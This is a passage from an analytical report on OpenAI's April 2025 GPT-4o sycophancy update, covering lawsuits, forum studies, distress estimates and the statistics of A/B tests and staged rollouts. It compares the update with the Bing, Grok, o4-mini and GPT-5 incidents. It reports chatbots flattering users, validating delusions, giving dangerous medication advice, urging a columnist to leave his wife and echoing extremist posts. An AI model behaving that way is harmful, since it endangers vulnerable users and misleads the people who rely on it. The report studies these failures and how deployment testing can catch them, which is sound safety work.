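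The two violent cases involve flattery less directly, but both have led to lawsuits. A woman suing over the Florida shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. In the other case, Soelberg believed that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation that ChatGPT confirmed this belief. He may have used the April version, but the killings came more than three months after the rollback.

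### How much harm could belong to the April version

Most of the Times's cases have no published dates, so nobody can simply count those that fall in the last week of April. A rough calculation can still show how large the April version's share might be. Suppose crises occurred at a steady rate under the March version and r times as often under the April version. If the two versions were the default for D days in total, and the April version for d of them, its expected share of the cases is

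$$\text{share} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (D-d)}$$

D is 133 days, from 27 March to 7 August 2025, and d is about five days. The values of r below are invented because nobody has measured r.

| How dangerous the April version was per day, compared with the March version | Expected share of cases | Out of 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous | 4% | 2 |
| 5 times | 16% | 8 |
| 10 times | 28% | 14 |
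| 26 times | About half | 25 |

To account for half the cases, the April version would need to have been about 26 times as dangerous per day. Cases that began before 27 March would lower its share further. The rollback probably prevented harm, and it would have prevented more the more dangerous the April version was by comparison. But the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and it stayed in use for more than three months.

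The formula assigns each crisis to a single version, but some crises involve more than one. Someone may have formed a strange belief while using the March version, received extravagant praise for it from the April version for four days, and then gone on discussing it with the restored March version. Restoring the old model would not have changed that person's mind. Georgetown Law asked how, if at all, OpenAI told users after the rollback that ChatGPT had been giving them replies that validated doubts or urged impulsive actions. Such a notice could have reached people the rollback did not help.

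### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026 San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve California cases under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them together.

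Lawyers for seven of the first eight plaintiffs argued that the cases belonged together because they involved "the same version of that product". Their memorandum, published with the order by the Superior Court of California, says that all eight concern GPT-4o and harms that arose "in or after April 2025". Five of the cases are about deaths, and survivors brought the other three. Adam Raine's case is one of the eight, so "the same version" cannot mean the April version. The lawyers were using GPT-4o's public name, which covered several models.

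The memorandum was written to persuade a court to group the cases, and it is careless in places, giving one dead man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. A complaint can also quote the most damaging parts of a long chat history and leave out the rest. But lawsuits can produce better evidence than press reports. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and collect terabytes of records. If those records show which version wrote each reply, the court could establish which replies each person got from the April version, though it would still have to decide whether those replies caused the harm.

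The main proceedings since then have been about procedure:

- In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the California proceedings would not resolve all of its claims.
- In August Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge of the coordinated cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Microsoft is also a defendant.
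- On 14 October eight states filed the suits against OpenAI mentioned earlier. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's injury or death.

Beyond sycophancy, the states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also allege that the company released new models too quickly, with too little safety testing. This allegation directly challenges iterative deployment as OpenAI practised it, but it covers years of releases and does not depend on the April update.

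People are still filing private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another suit that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died in 2026, so the April 2025 version is very unlikely to have been responsible. People did report dangerous medication advice in April 2025, but later models may have given such advice too.

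### Three years of posts on Reddit

Forum posts can show changes over time that a collection of crisis cases cannot. Dai and colleagues analysed posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds recurring topics without being told what to look for. They removed topics that were too general, too rare or irrelevant, which left 86. A language model then labelled each post, and the researchers tracked each topic's share of the daily posts.

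They smoothed the shares with a 30-day average and fitted a line whose slope could change only on certain dates:

$$\lambda(t) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \gamma_j \max(0,\, t-\tau_j)$$

Here λ(t) is the topic's expected share of posts on day t, β<sub>0</sub> is its starting level, each τ<sub>j</sub> is the date of a major OpenAI release, and γ<sub>j</sub> is the change in slope after that release. The researchers treated a change as stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

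The figures below show how much emotional posts increased after GPT-4o's launch. They compare January 2023 with each topic's later peak or, for emotional support, with the end of the study.

| Topic | January 2023 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment or companionship with AI | 0.6% | 3.8% in April 2025 |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% in November 2025 |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% in April 2025 |
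| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% in April 2025 |

Three of these topics peaked in April 2025, but the March version was the default for the first 23 days of that month, so the peaks alone don't implicate the April version. The study could not have found a change of slope at the April update, because it allowed changes at only twelve dates and the update was not one of them. The nearest was 16 April, when OpenAI released two other models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to brief spikes, since they were looking for long-term change.

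A finer, week-by-week analysis would have few posts to work with. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, a week has about 875 posts, of which about 33 (3.8%) would be about attachment. A doubling of that number would stand out, but a modest rise could easily be chance.

The real-time version of their method suggests that unusual conversations were increasing before the April version. Applied in hindsight, it would have raised an alert about spirituality and metaphysics as early as 5 March 2025, the month the strange emails reached Altman. But with stricter settings, meant for tracking many topics at once, the alert would have come as late as 29 May.

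A post about emotional support may not report harm. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The study is therefore good evidence that people were using ChatGPT in more intimate ways, but much weaker evidence that it was hurting them.

### Why OpenAI could not see the scale

OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress in April 2025, so it depended on emails and public complaints. The company could learn from these that something was wrong, but not how many people were in distress.

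The Raine lawsuit suggests that OpenAI already had some of the information it needed. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint alleges that the company's automated system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is right, the software detected individual warning signs, but nobody added them up or followed the trend in a user's conversations. A weekly count of such flags across all users would have been far more informative than the messages in OpenAI's inbox.

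OpenAI had evidence of this risk by 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI had also begun to study how ChatGPT affected people's feelings, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. The results gave OpenAI a reason to look closely at its heaviest users, but did not show how many people were in crisis.

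### The 0.07% estimate

OpenAI produced such a count after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. A team led by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. The team also found signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, though the two groups may overlap.

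Altman had written that serious problems could affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The 0.07% estimate fits that description but still represents many people. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the higher one counts people who might be vulnerable and the 0.07% counts only those who showed possible signs of illness.

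Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some people who would have psychosis or mania anyway will mention their beliefs to it. OpenAI also took the sample after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and it has no matching figure for April. The count of possible signs is also uncertain. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up about 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The method could also have missed people who were ill but used ChatGPT only for unrelated things, such as recipes.

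To estimate the effect of the April version, OpenAI would have needed to compare people who had it with similar people who did not:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{signs} \mid \text{April version}) - P(\text{signs} \mid \text{March version})$$

An A/B test provides that comparison because it assigns users to versions at random. If 0.07% of users normally showed such signs during a test, and the new version doubled the rate, a test with about 34,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million people in each group, which is still a small share of ChatGPT's users. Harm that develops more slowly would take a longer test to detect. OpenAI's A/B test of the April version measured approval and usage instead of these signs.

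## When small reversible steps limit harm, worked in numbers

An A/B test can reveal a harmful update while only a small share of users has it, but only if the company measures that harm. The examples below show how large such a test must be and how much protection a staged rollout adds. Figures without a source are illustrative.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show a sign of serious distress each week, as in OpenAI's later estimate for possible psychosis or mania. The number of people that an A/B test of a new version needs in each group is approximately

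$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the weekly rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally harmful versions would appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, define power as the probability of detecting a difference that really exists.

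| Rise in the rate | People needed per group | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 34,000 | 24 | 48 |
| 50% | 112,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 10% | 2.4 million | 1,680 | 1,850 |
| 1% | 225 million | 157,500 | 159,100 |

A service with 500 million weekly users could easily run the first three tests, since even two groups of 2.4 million make up about 1% of its users. The test for a doubling would cause about 24 extra cases, while releasing the same version to everyone would cause about 350,000 a week.

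A 1% rise in the number of people in distress is practically undetectable, because the test would have to include almost every user. At this scale, it would mean 3,500 more people each week, so a version can pass a very large test and still do considerable harm.

Harm to a small share of users is also hard to detect. If a new version doubles the rate of distress for only one user in fifty, the overall rate rises by 2%, assuming those users started at the same rate as everyone else. The company would need about 57 million users per version to detect that rise. If it knows in advance which users to examine, such as those with the longest conversations, 34,000 of them per version are enough, and a random group of 1.7 million would contain that many.

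Companies that check results repeatedly must also guard against false alarms. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) tested several monitoring methods on real data, checking hourly for a week. The method that treated every observation as independent raised too many false alarms, because actions by the same person resemble each other. Correcting for this brought the false alarm rate below 5%. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it counted distressed messages as though each came from a different person.

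### What a staged rollout saves

In a staged rollout, a company gives an update to a small share of users and increases the share in steps. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users, and a faulty update leads to one public complaint per 10,000 user-days. Staff recognise the problem after 1,000 complaints and take three more days to withdraw the update. Total exposure in user-days is then

$$E = \frac{K}{c} + R\,s\,N$$

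where K is the number of complaints that raises the alarm, c is the number of complaints per user-day, R is the response time in days, s is the share of users with the update and N is the number of daily users.

| Share with the update | Time until the alarm | User-days before the alarm | User-days during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 10 million | 300 million | 310 million |
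| 20% | 12 hours | 10 million | 60 million | 70 million |
| 5% | 2 days | 10 million | 15 million | 25 million |
| 1% | 10 days | 10 million | 3 million | 13 million |

Exposure before the alarm is always 10 million user-days, because it takes that much use to produce 1,000 complaints. Staging reduces exposure during the response to the alarm. Most of that reduction comes from going down to 5% of users. Going down to 1% avoids only 12 million more user-days and delays the alarm by eight days. At 5%, the alarm comes after two days, about as long as OpenAI took to give the April version to everyone.

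The reduction in exposure also depends on pausing the rollout as soon as the alarm sounds. Zhao and colleagues at Uber describe an example schedule of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users, with one day per step. With the complaint rate above, the alarm would come early on the third day. If the company held the share at 20% during its three-day response, total exposure would be 70 million user-days. If it let the schedule continue, the total would be about 196 million. Uber's system monitors results continuously and stops the rollout when a measurement gets worse, but the example measurements are successful logins, orders and app crashes, none of which would get worse because a chatbot was flattering users.

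Staging a good update delays its benefits. Holding an update at 5% of users for two days keeps it from 95 million people a day, or 190 million user-days. If one update in ten is faulty, staging prevents an average of 28.5 million faulty user-days per update and delays 171 million good ones. Staging is worthwhile if a day with the fault does at least six times as much harm as a day with a good update does good. A fault that encourages people to stop their medication would easily meet that condition, but it is less clear that one that merely annoys them would.

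A company can also set a limit on harm before it starts. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose choosing the size of each stage so that

$$P(R_T > B) \geq 1-\delta$$

R<sub>T</sub> is the update's total effect on the people who receive it, B is the largest acceptable loss, written as a negative number, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that loss. With five stages and a δ of 5%, for example, dividing δ equally allows a risk of about 1% at each stage. The algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and makes the next stage as large as that allows, up to half of all users.

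This works only if the company counts the right losses. If it measured thumbs-up ratings, a flattering update would count as a gain and reach the largest stage as fast as the algorithm allows.

The complaint calculation also assumes that people complain at the same rate when only a few of them have the update. In April, screenshots helped users realise that others had seen the same behaviour. Someone in a 5% stage might think the odd replies came from their own settings. If users in that stage complained a quarter as often, exposure before the alarm would rise to 40 million user-days and the total to 55 million. That is still far below 310 million, but the complaint rate could fall further. The users in OpenAI's A/B test, for example, had seemed to like the April version.

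### Drift across several updates

Small increases in harm can add up over successive updates. Suppose each update raises the weekly rate of distress by 10%, and before each release the company runs a test with 34,000 people per group, enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The table compares two ways of using that test.

| Update | Rate relative to the original version | Chance of detecting a rise since the last version | Chance of detecting a rise since the original version |
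|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 5% | 10% |
| 4th | 1.46 | 6% | 30% |
| 6th | 1.77 | 6% | 62% |
| 8th | 2.14 | 7% | 88% |

By the eighth update the rate has more than doubled. There is about a 39% chance that at least one of the eight comparisons with the previous version would have shown a rise, but the company could easily dismiss a single warning, because eight harmless updates would produce one by chance about 18% of the time. Comparing the eighth update with the original version would probably expose the change without a larger test.

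When a model drifts over several updates, rolling back the latest one also helps less, because the version before it may already have much of the fault, as the March version of GPT-4o apparently did.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied drift in medical software, or "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. The paper simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and gained 1.25 on another, with the two measures swapping roles at each update. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure. When the rule compared each update only with the version in use, both measures declined steadily. Requiring each update to pass against every earlier approved version controlled the decline.

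A fixed reference has a weakness too. In another simulation, the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing each update only with the first version let accuracy swing widely, because a poor update could still match that version. Feng and colleagues' stricter rules avoided these swings, but they were slower to approve good updates when the software was improving quickly. A chatbot company could therefore compare each update with both an old version and the best version so far.

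To compare an old version with a new one on live users, a company has to keep some people on the old one. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook similarly excludes a holdout group from all of its experiments, which lets it measure the combined, long-term effect of many changes. The people in the group also miss the improvements, so a chatbot company might prefer to run both versions on the same fixed prompts. That is enough to find faults in the replies themselves, but it cannot show how months of those replies affect a person.

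### What short tests miss

A short test can favour a worse product even when the company measures something it cares about. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements had become more useful than the results.

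Their remedy was to measure how often people came back, on the reasoning that satisfied users return more. This makes sense for a search engine, where poor results frustrate people. It would have failed in April 2025, because users of the flattering version were more likely to return each day.

Some effects take months to develop. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied people who gradually learned to ignore ads or pay more attention to them, in studies that typically lasted about three months. Short tests might have suggested that showing more ads made more money, but the longer studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

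When the experiment ended, both groups were given the same version of the product, so any remaining difference between them must have come from what they had experienced before. This separated the lasting change in people from the product's immediate effect. Applied to a chatbot, the same method would measure the harm that remains after a rollback. A company could give one group a flattering model and another a franker one for three months, then give both groups the franker model and see whether the first was still more dependent or more confident in false beliefs. The difficulty is that the company would be deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm.

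Google also showed the new advertisements to a freshly selected group each day. These people had almost always seen the old ones before, so comparing them with long-term users of the new version let Google track the change in behaviour as it developed, without waiting until the end.

Counting only active users can hide another kind of harm. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a streaming service that added advertisements between programmes. To two weeks of click data for 41,768 users, they added an artificial effect in which clicks rose at first while more people gradually left. The average effect in the first week was 0.32. The estimated long-term effect on people who stayed was 0.02, but the total effect, including people who left, was −0.70. Similarly, someone who stops using a chatbot after a crisis disappears from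 the averages for active users.

In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements and facts about the users. Their method did better than existing ones on data from two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million people. Such predictions can save time, but only if the early measurements contain some sign of the later harm.

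Frequent updates make long tests harder to run. Updates to GPT-4o up to April 2025 came at most 78 days apart, so to study one update for three months, OpenAI would have had to keep some users on it after releasing the next.

### Faults that are hidden, slow or irreversible

The staging example assumed a fault that people notice quickly. The next table changes the fault but keeps the 100 million daily users, the alarm at 1,000 complaints and the three-day response.

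| Type of fault | Exposure after full release | Exposure at a 5% stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: one complaint per 10,000 user-days | 310 million user-days | 25 million |
| Hidden: one complaint per million user-days | 1.3 billion | About 1 billion |
| Slow: the first signs appear after 60 days | 6.3 billion | 315 million |

Staging barely helps with the hidden fault if the company relies on complaints. At 5%, complaints would take 200 days to trigger the alarm, and in practice the company would have given the update to everyone long before that. The company needs to test for the harm directly, as in the first example, where a week's test could detect a doubling even if nobody complained.

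With the slow fault, staging cuts exposure by 95%, but only if the company holds the update at 5% of users for two months. Li and colleagues say Apple offers app developers a fixed seven-day schedule, which would end before the first signs of the fault appeared.

Adding users to a trial cannot make up for shortening it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting. One hundred million people using a chatbot for a day and one million using it for a hundred days both amount to 100 million user-days, but only the longer trial could reveal a dependence that takes two months to form.

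In a mathematical model where expansion is irreversible and a company may not bear all the harm it causes, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how fast the technology can expand and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. The result doesn't apply directly to a chatbot update that its developer can withdraw, but it is relevant to effects on users that last after the update is withdrawn.

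Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes a case for speed when only real use can reveal the harm. The model has two periods. A technology brings a benefit b in each period and may also do damage d. If full adoption always reveals the damage in time to withdraw the technology, the expected value of adopting it at once is

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

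where μ is the initial probability that the technology is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.4. Adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.54 in the second, so it is worthwhile overall. The early loss pays for knowing whether to continue.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth (1+δ)(b − μd), or −0.38, and the best choice with these numbers is not to adopt it. With a 30% chance of harm instead of 40%, the best choice would be to start with about 59% of users. Reversibility can therefore determine whether learning from real use makes sense. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best in a model where society learns about the risks over time.

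The argument for speed is weaker for ordinary chatbot updates than Gans's model implies. He assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of people who adopt, but 5% of ChatGPT's users are more than enough to reveal a common, visible fault. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume instead that adding testers beyond a certain number provides no more information. They recommend that a regulator decide whether to require a limited trial, then use its results to approve or stop the wider release. They also acknowledge that some consequences may appear only in the long run.

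Even full adoption may reveal little about hidden faults. If full adoption had only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology, a first period with no sign of harm would lower the probability that the technology is harmful from 40% to 37.5%. A company that heard no complaints might feel reassured despite having learned almost nothing.

Releasing in small stages can reduce irreversible harm but cannot prevent all of it. Suppose a visible fault causes one permanent injury per million user-days. In the staging example, full release would cause about 310 injuries and a 5% stage about 25. Ten would occur before the alarm in either case, and a smaller stage would not prevent them. To do so, the company would have to find the fault before release or use an alarm that triggers after fewer user-days. When a single misuse could be catastrophic, release to even one user can be too risky. OpenAI similarly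 says it tests extensively before launch for the most severe risks it knows about but relies partly on real use to discover subtler problems of tone and style.

These calculations support Harlan Stewart's argument that people caught the April flattery because it was so clumsy. With the same release schedule and rollback process, a model that flattered users more skilfully could have stayed in use for months.

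Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that developers learn what to test for from early, visible faults. Once engineers have seen a chatbot praise an absurd plan, they can write tests that also detect milder praise for a weak one. OpenAI admitted that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. Learning this way is a good reason to release while mistakes are still crude, provided they do little lasting damage. It is a weaker defence of the April launch, because OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy.

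Learning from visible faults can also give developers a false sense of progress. Suppose a model has ten faults that users notice and ten that they don't, and each release fixes two of the faults they notice. After five releases the complaints stop, but the ten unnoticed faults remain. The developer can avoid this only by using what it learned from the visible faults to search for related ones that nobody has reported.

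## Comparison with other updates and releases

One incident cannot show whether frequent updates are safer than rare ones. The table compares the fault in the April version with five others in widely used chatbots. Those five followed changes ranging from an accidental adjustment of one setting to the launch of a new product.

| Release | Size of the change | Who noticed | Time to reversal | Exposure | Was the reversal complete? |
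|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Major launch | Early users and journalists | 10 days from launch to the first limits | People admitted from a waiting list | No; Microsoft shortened conversations |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Routine update to the default model | Users | 4 to 5 days after full release | Up to 500 million weekly users | Yes, but the restored version also flattered people |
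| o4-mini, June 2025 | New version meant to adjust the length of replies | Automated monitoring | Less than a week | People using o4-mini; number unpublished | Yes, for the model |
| Grok, July 2025 | Change to its instructions | Users of X | About 16 hours | Public replies on X; number unpublished | Yes, for the instructions; copies of its posts remained |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Major release that removed GPT-4o | Users | 5 days | All logged-in users | No; only paying users got GPT-4o back |
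| GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 2026 | Accidental change to one setting | Not disclosed | 25 days | Users of that setting; number unpublished | Yes, for the setting |

The size of a change is a poor guide to how bad the fault will be or how long it will last. Grok's new instructions, only a few lines of text, produced the most extreme behaviour of the six. The slowest repair followed the change to a single setting.

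### A fault that software caught

o4-mini was a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. In early June 2025 the company released a new version intended to improve the length of its replies. On 6 June, less than a week later, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing that version because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Such flags usually mark messages that may break rules on subjects such as violence or sexual material. OpenAI did not describe the flagged content or say how large the increase was.

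Of the six cases, this one supports iterative deployment best. A change intended to adjust length had an unexpected side effect, and OpenAI found it without waiting for a public outcry. But OpenAI may not have reversed the change any faster than it did in April. The monitoring also worked because OpenAI was already counting that kind of fault. Compliments don't usually break content rules, so the same software would probably have missed April's flattery.

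A fault can last longer when nothing draws attention to it. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it also unintentionally lowered a third setting, Extended, which people choose for more thorough answers. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February. People who received a slightly less careful answer could not compare it with the better one they would otherwise have received.

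### Grok and Bing

Users of the social network X can call Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into public conversations. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. These included instructions to not worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and it began echoing extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

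OpenAI's system prompt in April had also told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe", although OpenAI said that line did not cause the flattery. Grok's fault was easier to catch because anyone on X could see its replies, whereas ChatGPT conversations are private and outsiders saw only those that users shared. xAI also had only text to replace, but people had read and copied Grok's posts before the company deleted them.

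Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an earlier example of a large launch going wrong. Microsoft added the chatbot, which used a new OpenAI model, to its search engine on 7 February 2023 and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. In long conversations, its replies could become hostile or strangely emotional. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, received messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. On 15 February, Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Two days later, the company limited conversations to five turns.

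Microsoft also reported in its post of 15 February that 71% of users' ratings of the AI answers were positive. As in the A/B test of the April version, users gave good ratings on average even though the system had a serious fault.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. This is the usual argument for learning from real use, but not a fully convincing one here, because someone had already complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that a test version called Sydney was rude. Microsoft could also have tested the chatbot in long conversations before launch, as researchers later did with ChatGPT.

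The Bing launch greatly expanded what the product could do, but only a limited number of people could use it. By contrast, OpenAI expected the April update to be a subtle change and gave it to everyone within two days.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o for most of them. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the model menu for all paying users.

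Three days later OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a warmer personality because users had found it too reserved. The new version might begin a reply with "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Public complaints pushed OpenAI away from excessive praise in April and towards a warmer manner in August. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the August change carried a risk, since training models to be warmer made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. Both corrections were quick, which shows that OpenAI responds to complaints but not that each correction made the model better for users. To check that, OpenAI needed a separate measure of sycophancy, which it had in August but not in April.

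Even paying users did not fully regain access to GPT-4o. In late September, Turley confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, describes this switching as part of the continuing dispute over GPT-4o.

### Attachment after a reversal

Two studies of the #keep4o posts show why restoring a model does not undo the effects of its removal on users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. One student had told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

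Many people also objected to having no choice of model. Paying customers compared the model's removal to losing a trusted colleague, and some called choosing a model a basic right. Lai found that posts describing the change as coercive were more likely to use the language of rights, although the data cannot show that the lack of choice caused the protest.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience. The percentages therefore apply to the protest, not to GPT-4o's users in general.

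Wu followed the hashtag for longer and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose sharply in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. It peaked around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT after 15 days' notice. Restoring GPT-4o had delayed its loss for paying users by about six months but had not ended users' attachment to it.

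About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could have up to two reasons, and the most common are listed below.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |

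Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about switching to another model or finding another way to carry on. Most people in the movement were arguing against replacement rather than planning for it.

This study has its own weaknesses. A language model, GPT-4o mini, categorized the posts, and the accounts averaged almost ten posts each. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The 6,270 accounts would have amounted to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than 700 million in September 2025. Many others may have felt the same without posting, but there is no way to count them from these posts.

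The two reversals differ partly in how long people had been using the model. OpenAI withdrew the April version after about five days, which gave people little time to build habits or relationships around it. GPT-4o, across all its versions, had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI could change the model just as easily in both cases, but the change after 451 days was much harder on some users. If a flattering model stays in use long enough for people to become attached to it, withdrawing it also causes distress.

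Users have also become attached to later models. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans were mourning the model and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

The retirement of GPT-4o also made it harder to check what happened in April 2025. According to Wu, OpenAI had still not given developers an unchanging version of the March model by the time of the study, and in February 2026 it removed the model name that gave them the latest ChatGPT version. The newest unchanging version still available dated from November 2024, so outside researchers had no official way to retest the March model.

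### How many updates OpenAI withdrew

A count of all the updates to ChatGPT's default model gives a better idea of how often they go wrong. The count below combines OpenAI's two public lists, one about its models and one about ChatGPT as a whole. It covers every announced change to the default model for text conversations, including changes to only the model's instructions and changes that only paying users received. It leaves out voice and coding models, and the smaller models that people get after using up their allowance.

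| Period | Updates | Average gap | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 12 August 2024 to 12 May 2025 | 7 | 46 days | 1 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6, 7 August 2025 to 7 October 2026 | 14 | 33 days | 0 |
| Total | 21 | | 1 |

OpenAI therefore withdrew one update in 21, or about 5%. If the partial reversal of the GPT-5 launch also counts, the figure is two in 21, or about 10%. The count ends before the release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

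The average gap between listed updates to the default model was shorter after the April incident, so the list is no evidence that the incident led OpenAI to update the model less often. However, OpenAI may have announced more of its changes afterwards.

None of the 15 updates since April 2025 has been withdrawn, but this is weak evidence that updates have become safer. If 18% of updates were bad enough to withdraw, 15 in a row would still pass without a withdrawal about one time in twenty. For all 21 updates, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying withdrawal rate runs from 0.1% to 24%.

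The count also cannot show whether small updates are safer than large ones. Seven of the 21 updates and releases introduced a model with a new number, and OpenAI partly reversed one of them, GPT-5. The other 14 adjusted an existing model, and OpenAI withdrew one. With so few cases, the difference between one in seven and one in 14 could easily be chance.

### What the count leaves out

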